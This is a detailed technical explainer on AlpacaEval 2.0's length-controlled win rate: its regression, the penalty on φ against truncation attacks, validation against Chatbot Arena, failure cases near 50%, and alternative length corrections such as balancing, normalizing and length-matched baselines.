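For each instruction x, Dubois and colleagues predict the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model m to the baseline b:

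q(m beats b on x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_mb · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of d over the instructions. Everything inside the brackets is in log odds, and the logistic function, logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), converts log odds to a probability.

The correction is meant to isolate the model term, θ_m − θ_b, which is the part of m's lead or deficit that length and the choice of instruction don't account for.

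A positive length term favors m. The model m does better on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's if φ is positive, and worse if φ is negative.

The instruction term accounts for a baseline that is better at some tasks than at others. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a baseline that is unusually good at coding. Each instruction has a number γ that measures how hard it is for the baseline, and other models are more likely to win when γ is high. The coefficient ψ measures how closely a model's results follow this pattern. The evaluated model doesn't affect how hard an instruction is for the baseline, but including γ explains some of the variation in the verdicts and so makes the other estimates more precise.

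The regression estimates φ separately for each evaluated model. Each estimate describes how the verdicts on that model's answers vary with their length, and it also reflects any tendency of the longer answers to be better, so φ does not directly measure the judge's length bias.

### The length term

Dubois and colleagues use tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, because they expect extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The function rises steeply around zero and then flattens out:

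| Scaled difference in length (d/s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(d/s) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

The first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76 to the tanh term, and the third adds only 0.03. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, length can add at most φ to the log odds. With φ = 0.8, length can raise a 50% chance of winning to at most 69%. A linear term would have no such limit, and a few answers thousands of words long could largely determine its slope.

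Dividing by s is necessary because tanh levels off at small inputs. The tanh of 5 is 0.9999, so without scaling, an answer five characters longer than the baseline's would count about as much as one 5,000 characters longer. Scaling also makes the unit of length mostly irrelevant, because switching from characters to tokens divides d and s by about the same factor. However, answers with a lot of code or in several languages can have unusual numbers of tokens per character.

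LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, instead scales the difference in tokens by dividing it by the combined length of the two answers. An extra 100 tokens then counts for more when the shorter answer has 100 tokens (100/300, or 0.33) than when it has 1,000 (100/2,100, or 0.05). In AlpacaEval's formula, 100 extra tokens count the same in both cases.

Centering the length difference by subtracting its mean, as statistical software often does when scaling a variable, would be a mistake here. The correction sets the length term to zero, and zero has to mean that the two answers are equally long. If a model writes 600 characters more than the baseline on average, zero on a centered scale would mean "600 characters longer", and setting the term to zero would leave most of the model's advantage from length in place.

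### Why the result still behaves like a win rate

Like the raw win rate, the LC win rate is 50% for a model against itself, and two models' LC win rates against each other add up to 100%. Both properties hold because each term in the regression is antisymmetric, meaning that it changes sign when the two models swap places.

Swapping turns θ_m − θ_b into θ_b − θ_m, and the same happens to ψ. The length difference d becomes −d, and tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), so the length term changes sign too, as long as φ stays the same in both directions. The total log odds therefore go from u to −u. Because logistic(−u) = 1 − logistic(u), a fitted preference of 59% becomes 41%. When a model faces itself, every term is zero and logistic(0) is 0.5. (In that case d and s are both zero, so code has to treat 0/0 as zero.)

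Any added control, such as one for lists, must also change sign when the two models swap and equal zero when a model is compared with itself. The difference between the two answers' bullet-point counts meets both requirements. Their total doesn't, because it stays the same when the models swap. Subtracting a leaderboard-wide mean from the length difference would give a model compared with itself a nonzero length term, so its win rate would no longer be 50%.

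### Fitting the regression

On a leaderboard with a single baseline, θ_b and ψ_b are constants, and the fit can absorb them into the evaluated model's own coefficients. That leaves θ, φ and ψ for each model and γ for each instruction. With 128 models and 805 instructions, the fit estimates 1,189 parameters from 103,040 verdicts.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the parameters in two stages. They first fit one regression to all the models together, with the coefficient on γ fixed at one, and keep only the 805 values of γ. Then they hold γ fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, using only that model's 805 verdicts.

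Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one doesn't change the scores already on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that re-estimating γ with each new model would give better values, but didn't think the improvement justified constantly changing the published scores.

The fit minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for each verdict is

−[ y · ln q + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q) ]

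where y is the probability the judge gave to the evaluated model and q is the regression's prediction. (The loss printed in the paper leaves out the logarithm and the minus sign.) The formula accepts any y between 0 and 1. Some standard software for logistic regression accepts only wins and losses. A verdict of 0.8 can then go in twice, as a win with weight 0.8 and as a loss with weight 0.2.

To prevent overfitting, Dubois and colleagues use L2 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients and so pulls them toward zero. They combine it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the regression on each part after fitting it to the other four. Researchers usually do this to choose the penalty strength that gives the best predictions.

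Three coefficients are few to estimate from 805 verdicts, but a weak model's verdicts carry little information because almost all of them are losses. Alpaca 7B's raw win rate of 2.6% is equivalent to about 21 wins. Its φ depends on whether those few wins came with longer answers, so it is less certain than the φ of a model that wins half the time.

### The penalty on φ

Dubois and colleagues also add a weak penalty on φ to stop one kind of cheating. Suppose (with invented numbers) that someone leaves the best 5% of a model's answers unchanged and cuts the rest to a few characters. The unchanged answers are about as long as the baseline's and win 60% of the time, while the shortened ones win 3% of the time. The raw win rate falls to about 6%.

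A regression without the penalty can fit these results exactly. It sets θ to 0.41, which gives 60% at equal length, and φ to 3.88, which gives 3% when tanh is close to −1. According to this fit, the short answers lose only because they are short. The LC win rate is then 60%, ten times the raw win rate, although most of the answers are worthless.

With a penalty, a φ as large as 3.88 adds a lot to the loss. Lowering θ instead gives a smaller loss, and this attributes the model's lost comparisons to poor quality. The length term then explains only what θ does not.

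Dubois and colleagues tried such an attack on GPT-4's answers. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty therefore removed about three fifths of the gain from the attack, leaving 8.5 percentage points.

Pulling φ toward zero also weakens the length correction for models whose outputs haven't been manipulated to raise their score. A good model that gives short answers will have its win rate raised slightly less than it should be. Dubois and colleagues found the effect on such unmanipulated models imperceptible.

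### From the fit to the LC win rate

Once the coefficients are known, the correction deletes the length term and averages the predictions over the instructions:

winrate_LC(m, b) = 100 · E[ logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

"Equal length" here means the length of the baseline's answer to the same instruction, so it varies from one instruction to the next.

In a simple example, a benchmark has three instructions, and a wordy model and a terse model both have θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8. The baseline's coefficients are zero, and there is no instruction term. The scaled length differences are +2, +1 and −0.5 for the wordy model and −2, −1 and +0.5 for the terse one. The log odds for each instruction are θ plus φ times the tanh of the scaled difference.

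| Model | Scaled difference | Length term | Log odds | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | +2 | +0.77 | +0.37 | 59% |
| Wordy | +1 | +0.61 | +0.21 | 55% |
| Wordy | −0.5 | −0.37 | −0.77 | 32% |
| Terse | −2 | −0.77 | −1.17 | 24% |
| Terse | −1 | −0.61 | −1.01 | 27% |
| Terse | +0.5 | +0.37 | −0.03 | 49% |

The wordy model's raw win rate is the average of its three preferences, about 49%, and the terse model's is 33%. Without the length term, every preference is logistic(−0.4), or 40%. The correction lowers the wordy model's win rate by 9 points and raises the terse model's by 7. The raw gap of about 16 points disappears because the two models differ only in the length of their answers.

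A wordy model can get the same numbers as the terse model if its judge penalizes length. If φ is −0.8 and the scaled differences are +2, +1 and −0.5, the length terms are the same as in the last three rows, and the correction raises the score from 33% to 40%. This could happen with the judges from 2026 that penalize padding.

The wordy model's three scaled length differences average +0.83. Centering them would make zero stand for that average, so with the same θ and φ the "corrected" preference would be logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 · tanh(0.83)), or 54%. That is higher than the raw win rate, and it still includes the benefit of the extra length.

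An instruction term lets the preference at equal length vary between instructions. If the term is +1, 0 and −1 on the three instructions, the preferences are 65%, 40% and 20%, and the LC win rate is their average, 41.5%. Applying the logistic function to the average log odds of −0.4 would instead give 40.1%, so the averaging has to come last.

Comparing the average fitted preference, with the length term left in, to the raw win rate can catch errors in the code. In a logistic regression without penalties, fitting adjusts θ until the two match exactly. With weak penalties they should still be close. If they are several points apart, the penalty is too strong or there is a bug.

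Two real models on the leaderboard closely resemble the wordy and terse models. Length control raises the win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers average 1,140 characters, from 15.8% to 30.2%. It lowers the win rate of Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16, a preference-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel whose answers average 2,616 characters, from 34.9% to 30.0%. This eliminates the Mistral model's 19-point lead in raw win rate.

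A model's average length doesn't always predict the direction of the correction. Guanaco-13B writes less than the baseline on average (1,774 characters against 2,049), yet its score falls from 3.5% to 3.0%. This can happen if φ is negative for that model, or if it gives its longer answers on the instructions it has some chance of winning.

The regression estimates the effect of length only from differences in the length of a model's own answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both longer and shorter answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

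### Predicting a direct comparison

Since all the models on the leaderboard share one scale, their coefficients also predict how any two of them would do against each other:

winrate_LC(m1, m2) = 100 · E[ logistic( θ_m1 − θ_m2 + (ψ_m1 − ψ_m2) · γ_x ) ]

Suppose a tuned model has θ = −0.4 and its base model has θ = −2.0, again with no instruction term. Their LC win rates against the baseline are 40% and 12%. The difference in θ is 1.6, so the tuned model should beat the base model 83% of the time at equal length.

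The prediction assumes that a model that beats a strong opponent will beat a weak one more easily. Judges sometimes violate this by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested for such cycles with groups of three models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and ran each comparison in both orders. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles were more common when the three models were closer in strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not show that pattern.

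The prediction is therefore least reliable for similar models, such as a well-prompted base model and its tuned version. For these, it is better to have the judge compare their answers directly, with one model as the baseline, and fit the length regression to those verdicts.

### Using another baseline or judge

The software lets users supply their own baseline answers and choose another judge. Setting both explicitly is safer because the README on PyPI gives conflicting defaults. In the main text, the default baseline is GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the default judge returns probabilities. The help text for the evaluation command, which seems to predate version 2.0, lists answers from text-davinci-003 and a different GPT-4 Turbo judge.

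The README doesn't explain what happens to γ when the baseline is not GPT-4 Turbo. The software might reuse the values from the GPT-4 Turbo leaderboard, estimate new ones or leave the term out. Anyone who changes the baseline should check the code of their installed version.

Reusing the old values may do little harm. They describe which instructions were hard for GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo itself, and another baseline will have different strengths. But the fit for each model estimates a new coefficient on γ. If the old difficulties are unrelated to the new verdicts, that coefficient will be close to zero and the term will have almost no effect. The main drawback is then a loss of precision. A different set of instructions has no old values to reuse.

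Estimating γ properly takes many models, because with only a base model and its tuned version, each instruction's γ would rest on just two verdicts. One solution is to have the new judge compare stored answers from, say, 20 leaderboard models with the new baseline's answers. That takes 16,100 judgments, which would cost between $5 and $117 at the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid for current judges, and probably more because AlpacaEval's answers can be long. Models that almost always lose to the new baseline would be a poor choice, since verdicts on them reveal little about which instructions are harder for the baseline.

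Leaving γ out is simpler and often good enough. The regression then has only θ and φ, as in the worked example. This can introduce bias if the evaluated model tends to write longer answers to instructions that are hard for the baseline, because φ will then absorb part of the effect of difficulty.

Values of θ from regressions with and without γ are not comparable. In the example with instruction terms of +1, 0 and −1, θ was −0.4 and the LC win rate was 41.5%. Without the instruction term, θ would have to be about −0.34 to give the same win rate. Comparisons between the two kinds of fit should therefore use LC win rates.

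### What to report

An LC win rate depends on several choices that the number itself doesn't reveal:

| Choice | Official AlpacaEval 2.0 setting | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | gpt-4-1106-preview, returning probabilities | the size of φ and possibly its sign |
| Baseline | stored GPT-4 Turbo answers | which model scores 50% and what length counts as equal |
| Length unit | written only as "len" in the formula | usually little |
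| Generation limit | 2,000 tokens | how many answers break off before the end |
| Instruction difficulty (γ) | estimated once from the leaderboard models | the precision of θ and φ |

The official protocol, which papers such as *SP^2DPO* report using, determines most of these choices, but whoever runs the model chooses the settings for generating the answers.

The generation limit can affect the length correction as well as the answers. If the limit is too low, the model's longest answers break off mid-sentence and are likely to lose. An answer cut off at 500 tokens is also shorter than a baseline answer of 800, so the regression may attribute its loss to length. This is an accidental version of the truncation attack, and it can inflate the LC win rate. Evaluators should also report how many answers reached the limit.

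*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes its evaluation in more detail than many papers do. It compares trained models with either GPT-4 or the instruction-tuned model they started from, and gives a sampling temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,024 new tokens, about half the official limit. But it reports 841 instructions, when AlpacaEval has 805, and describes the correction as adjusting for the length of the prompt instead of the answers. A reader can't tell whether the evaluation differed from the official one or the description is wrong.

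Publishing the data would resolve most of these doubts. AlpacaEval's maintainers ask anyone who adds a model to the leaderboard to submit the model's answers, the judge's verdicts and the fitted weights. The software can recompute LC win rates from stored verdicts, so readers with these files can repeat the correction with a different length unit or without γ.

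## Checking whether the correction works

If length control works, a model should gain little by writing longer answers, and the corrected ranking should match human judgment at least as well as the uncorrected one. Dubois and colleagues tested both predictions on AlpacaEval 2.0. The results are good overall but weakest for the lowest-scoring models, which base models are likely to resemble.

### Asking for longer or shorter answers

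A metric has high length gameability if just telling a model to be brief or detailed changes its score a lot. Dubois and colleagues measured this with six models under three prompts. One was the ordinary prompt, another added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and a third asked for the most concise answer that still included all the necessary information.

The table gives the win rates in percent. The range columns convert the distance between each model's lowest and highest score to log odds.

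| Model | Raw: concise / ordinary / detailed | Raw range (log odds) | LC: concise / ordinary / detailed | LC range (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 1.80 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 0.72 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 1.07 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 | 0.62 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 1.16 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 | 0.67 |
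| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 0.61 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 0.38 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 | 0.44 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw score moved by 41 points and its LC score by fewer than 10. The normalized standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. (The project's README gives a fall from about 21% to about 6%.)

The effect of length control differed widely between models. It removed nearly all of the variation for Mixtral, about 40% of it for Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4, and none for Alpaca 7B. Alpaca wins so few comparisons that its result could be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that the correction works on very weak models.

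The ideal range is probably not zero, because a detailed answer can include something useful that a concise one leaves out. Some of the remaining variation may therefore reflect real differences in quality, and some may be length bias that the regression missed. A prompt that lengthens all of a model's answers by a similar amount creates few of the differences that the regression uses to estimate the effect of length, so that effect can end up in θ, the term for the model itself.

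*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) reports a similar test on its Arena-Hard benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, using a regression that controls for markdown as well as length. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for more markdown hardly changed the uncorrected score (44.9) and lowered the controlled one to 34.9. Unless the extra markdown came with worse content, the judge had not rewarded it, and the correction lowered the score too far.

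### Changes to the leaderboard

Length control rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024. A positive number in the last column means that the model moved up.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
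| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Proprietary models, which often write less, gained the most from the correction. Snorkel's Mistral model went from almost 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to 10 points behind it. Guanaco 13B fell 12 places by losing half a point, so changes in rank near the bottom mean little.

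Dubois and colleagues found the largest drops in rank among open models trained with RLHF. They consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. It is equally consistent with preference training having taught those models to write more, without anyone targeting the benchmark. The shifts show only that the correction changes the ranking, and human judgments are needed to tell whether the new ranking is better.

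### Agreement with human voters

Dubois and colleagues checked the correction against votes on Chatbot Arena. Over 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, was 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The developers also used this correlation to compare several possible corrections before choosing one, so 0.98 may slightly overstate the agreement.

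Other groups have found lower correlations. Li, Chiang and colleagues tested 20 of the Arena's top models. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a benchmark where models debate each other, reports correlations for nine models. Raju, Jain and colleagues tested ten models in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024).

| Test | Models | LC AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
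|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.98 | not given | not given |
| Li, Chiang and colleagues, all English votes | 20 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Li, Chiang and colleagues, hard prompts, style controlled | 20 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Raju and colleagues | 10 | 0.30 | not given | 0.19 |

All three outside groups were promoting their own benchmarks, and correlations tend to be lower when the models are closer in strength. The 0.30 deserves little weight because, with ten models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Arena-Hard's 0.19 is also hard to reconcile with the same table's 75.5% rate of confident agreement between Arena-Hard and the Arena on model pairs.

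A correlation of 0.92 is still high, but LC AlpacaEval and the Arena put about 21 of the 190 pairs of models in opposite orders. That count follows from Kendall's tau, a measure based on pairs of models, which Li, Chiang and colleagues report as 0.78. None of the outside tests includes AlpacaEval's raw win rate, so they can't show whether length control improved the ranking. The only evidence that it did is the original comparison, which had a p-value of 0.07.

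Arena voters also favor longer answers, and the human ranking changed when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and markdown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emojis and emotional tone to the possible influences on votes. Scale AI also controls for length and formatting in its leaderboard of human votes. If a judge favored length exactly as much as the voters do, its ranking would match theirs best without any correction. The rise to 0.98 therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favored length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias.

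A human ranking that is also corrected for length would be a better comparison. The ranking in the third row of the table comes close, and LC AlpacaEval does slightly worse against it than MT-Bench, which has no length correction. But that ranking also controls for markdown and covers only hard prompts, so the lower figure may have nothing to do with length.

Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the gaps between models. A correction that wrongly halved every gap would leave the order unchanged and score just as well on this test. Someone who wants to know how much of a tuned model's lead remains at equal length needs accurate gaps, and none of these comparisons tests whether the gaps are accurate.

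Agreement with voters is also a limited goal. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares the preferences of language-model judges with more concrete measures of alignment and finds no correlation between them. Length control removes one source of this mismatch, but a high LC win rate still shows only that a judge prefers the model's answers.

### Truncation and other exploits

Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, and its raw win rate was 3.7%. Without the penalty on φ, the length coefficient, its length-controlled win rate would have been 25.9%, higher than Claude 2.1's 25.3%. With the penalty, it was 12.2%, still about twice the 5.9% of Alpaca 7B, whose answers were not cut.

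The penalty therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The same problem can arise unintentionally if a base model often stops after a few words, because its bad answers will then be its short ones.

Length control does not prevent other exploits either. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng reached a top-ranked LC win rate of 86.5% with a model that gives the same answer to every instruction.

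### One judge and mostly simple instructions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single judge, GPT-4 Turbo. When Dubois and colleagues rescored five models with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, the models kept the same order but the gaps between them changed. Mistral Large led the June 2023 GPT-4 by 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 7.7 with Claude and by 11.2 with Mistral Large itself, which may have favored its own answers. The judges from 2026 penalize padding, but none of these three is known to, so the correction remains largely untested on judges that do.

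Ayyagari ranked models by raw win rate but rechecked some of the results for length. Three judges had all placed Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Ayyagari first kept only the instructions where a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. He separately fitted a logistic regression for each model and predicted its score at equal length. After these adjustments, the order of the two models depended on the judge and the method. Qwen3-Next-80B's lead over Qwen3-235B is much easier to trust, because it held with every judge under both adjustments, even though Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers.

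The instructions are another limit because they are fairly simple and all in English. Raju and colleagues found that most are general chat, with few about coding, medicine, finance, law or mathematics. As evidence that the instructions are representative, the README cites an earlier finding that win rates on them closely matched those on requests people had typed into Alpaca's public demo (R² = 0.97). That is reassuring about everyday chatbot requests in 2023, but less so about specialized work.

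A judge's preference for length may also vary by subject. On coding questions, Raju and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o seemed to prefer answers with detailed explanations even when the code was worse, and they changed the judge's prompt to counter this. AlpacaEval's regression fits one φ per model across all subjects. If the judge favors length strongly on coding questions and hardly at all elsewhere, the correction will be too weak on coding questions and too strong on the rest.

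The regression also doesn't control for formatting. When only one of two answers had a list, version 1's judge chose that answer 69% of the time and the crowd workers chose it 61% of the time. If tuning teaches a model to use more lists, any advantage this gives it can remain in the LC win rate.

### Scores of exactly 50

The LC win rate can also fail when a model is about as good as the baseline. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) used DPO to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B that differed in which layers received the trainable weights. The current version of the paper has AlpacaEval results from July 2026, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. "Starting model" in the table means Qwen2.5-7B before this training.

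| Version | Raw win rate ± standard error | LC win rate ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.22 ± 1.72 | 50.00 ± 0.00 |
| Same number of weights as "middle layers", spread over all layers | 51.77 ± 1.72 | 50.00 ± 0.00 |
| Middle layers | 52.45 ± 1.72 | 50.00 ± 0.00 |
| All layers, about three times as many weights | 54.16 ± 1.72 | 53.98 ± 0.02 |

Three models have an LC win rate of exactly 50.00. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the regularization penalty and warn that this score is not a test of equivalence. Cross-validation probably makes the penalty this strong. If the regression predicts the verdicts barely better than chance, the best-scoring penalty may be one that shrinks every coefficient to almost zero, which makes every prediction 50%.

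The three raw win rates are within 1.5 standard errors of 50%, while the fourth is 2.4 standard errors above it. The estimator therefore seems to have acted like a crude significance test, returning 50.00 whenever the evidence of a difference was weak. But weak evidence of a difference doesn't show that the true win rate is 50%. The starting model's raw result, for example, is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 49% to 56%.

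This can badly distort a comparison between models. Training all layers raised the raw win rate by 1.9 points over the starting model and the LC win rate by 4.0. The LC gain is larger mainly because the starting model's score was pulled down to 50, not because length had been hiding half of the benefit. Chen and colleagues rightly drew no conclusion from these scores.

The standard errors are misleading too. With 805 verdicts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error should be about 1.7 points, and adjusting for length can't reduce it to 0.02. The smaller figure probably measures only how much the regression's predictions vary from one instruction to the next, and leaves out the uncertainty in the coefficients.

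A bootstrap gives a more realistic error estimate. It draws 805 instructions at random with replacement, refits the regression, recomputes the LC win rate and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. A comparison of two models should use the same instructions for both in each draw and record the difference between their scores. Ayyagari used a paired bootstrap on raw win rates and found that, depending on the judge, two to four of the nine neighboring pairs in a ranking of ten models were too close to separate. The main reason was the limited number of instructions, which length control does not change.

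Smaller test sets make the problem worse. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) requires about 400 items per comparison for length-controlled win rates and reports only raw win rates for smaller groups. Its length-controlled and raw win rates agreed within one or two points, but translations of the same text usually have similar lengths. Open-ended answers vary more in length, so 400 is better treated as a minimum.

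### Signs that an LC win rate is unreliable

- The score is exactly 50.00 for a model other than the baseline, or its standard error is close to zero.
- The raw win rate is below about 5%, which leaves the regression with roughly 40 wins or fewer out of 805.
- Nearly all of the model's answers are longer than the baseline's, or nearly all are shorter, so the prediction at equal length has little data behind it.
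- Many answers are empty, only a few words long or broken off at the generation limit. In the same evaluation by Chen and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 8B models left 53 to 67 of the 805 answers empty.
- The test set has fewer than about 400 instructions.
- The order of two models changes with the judge or with the method of adjusting for length.
- The source leaves out the raw win rate, the average answer lengths or the name of the judge.

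## Other ways to control for length

The LC regression uses verdicts on answers of different lengths to predict verdicts at equal length, so it is least reliable when one model's answers are nearly always longer. Some alternatives adjust the same stored verdicts differently. Others need new judgments because they either compare answers already similar in length or use a model to rewrite one of the answers.

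### Balancing and normalizing stored verdicts

AlpacaEval users proposed two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the answers' lengths. Dubois and colleagues got the best results with a logistic function of the average difference in length, with a temperature that sets the strength of the correction.

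They compared both with the LC win rate. The truncation column gives the points gained from the attack that cut most of GPT-4's answers short.

| Method | Gain from truncation | Length gameability | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |

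Balancing fails badly under truncation because the two groups count equally, however few instructions one of them contains. Under this attack, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the balanced win rate was 44.5%. The few answers still longer than the baseline's counted for half of the balanced rate, so they must have won 85% to 89% of the time.

Even without an attack, a small group can make the balanced win rate noisy. If a tuned model writes the longer answer on 765 of the 805 instructions, the other 40 contribute a standard error of up to 4 points to the balanced win rate, compared with at most 1.8 points for the raw win rate. Balancing also ignores how much longer an answer is. If a model's longer answers exceed the baseline's by 1,500 characters and its shorter ones fall short by 50, the model keeps much of its advantage from length.

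Normalizing resists truncation better because a very low win rate stays low when multiplied by a modest factor. But two models' normalized win rates against each other may not add up to 100%, and a single rate can exceed 100%. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time and writes more, and that the divisor is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B (invented numbers). Their normalized win rates are 58.3% and 37.5%, which add up to 95.8%. A terse model that won 90% of its comparisons and also had a divisor of 0.8 would score 112.5%.

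A reader can apply normalization to a paper that published only the raw win rate and the average lengths. However, the temperature has to come from other data, and the result depends on it.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Matching gives the judge answers of about equal length, so there is no need to predict what would happen at equal length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) developed AdapAlpaca, a matched version of AlpacaEval, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, and it tends to rise with length.

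To test the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions under prompts that changed desirability but kept entropy about the same. GPT-4 Turbo also judged these answers against its ordinary ones. Answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of loosely related detail won well under half of the comparisons. Ordinary answers pasted three times in a row also won well under half, so this judge did not reward every kind of extra length.

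The researchers then varied the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed answers. Concise answers won 16.0% of the time against ordinary ones, and detailed answers won 65.8%. Their "Quality Enhancement" prompt, which asked for detail, relevance and logic together, raised the win rate to 70.2%.

These results fit the proposed split but don't prove it. A request for detail changes length and information together, so the experiment can't show whether the judge rewarded the information or the length. The entropy measure also rose by only about a quarter between answers averaging 146 words and those averaging 913.

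AdapAlpaca replaces AlpacaEval's single set of baseline answers with five. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer to every instruction in each of five length ranges: 0–200 words, 200–400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the baseline answer in the same length range, so a 150-word answer is no longer compared with one of 364 words, the average for the original baseline.

The five sets also test the LC win rate, since the same model wrote all of them. Each row below compares one set with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

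| Requested length (words) | Mean length (words) | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Length control works fairly well in the first four rows. In the last row, the raw win rate is 4 points lower than in the row above, and the LC win rate is 18 points lower. Answers of 800 to 1,000 words are almost always longer than the ordinary ones, which is when the regression is least reliable.

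Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work in technology judge the answers, five for each part of the data. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three prompts. "Ordinary" means the opposing answer was AlpacaEval's usual baseline, and "matched" means it came from the same range of lengths.

| Prompt | People, ordinary | Judge, ordinary | Judge, ordinary, LC | People, matched | Judge, matched |
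|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched answers, the judge's win rate was within 1.2 points of the human win rate in all three cases, and in six more with answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. With ordinary opponents, it was 2 to 5 points away. The human raters favored detail about as strongly as the judge did. From the concise to the detailed answers, the win rate rose by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when the model did.

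Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is unreliable because it is 24 points above the human figure for concise answers. That comparison is unfair, because people judged answers of unequal length and the LC win rate predicts a verdict at equal length. Human win rates against answers of matched length are a better standard. By that standard, the LC win rate is 5.6 points too high for concise answers, 1.9 too low for detailed ones and 9.5 too low for Quality Enhancement. For concise answers from Llama and Qwen, it is 18 and 22 points too high.

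Even the matched figures are imperfect because the ranges are wide enough to group a 20-word answer with a 190-word one. This may be why people still preferred the matched opponent to GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers 70% of the time. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that writing to a required length can change an answer's quality.

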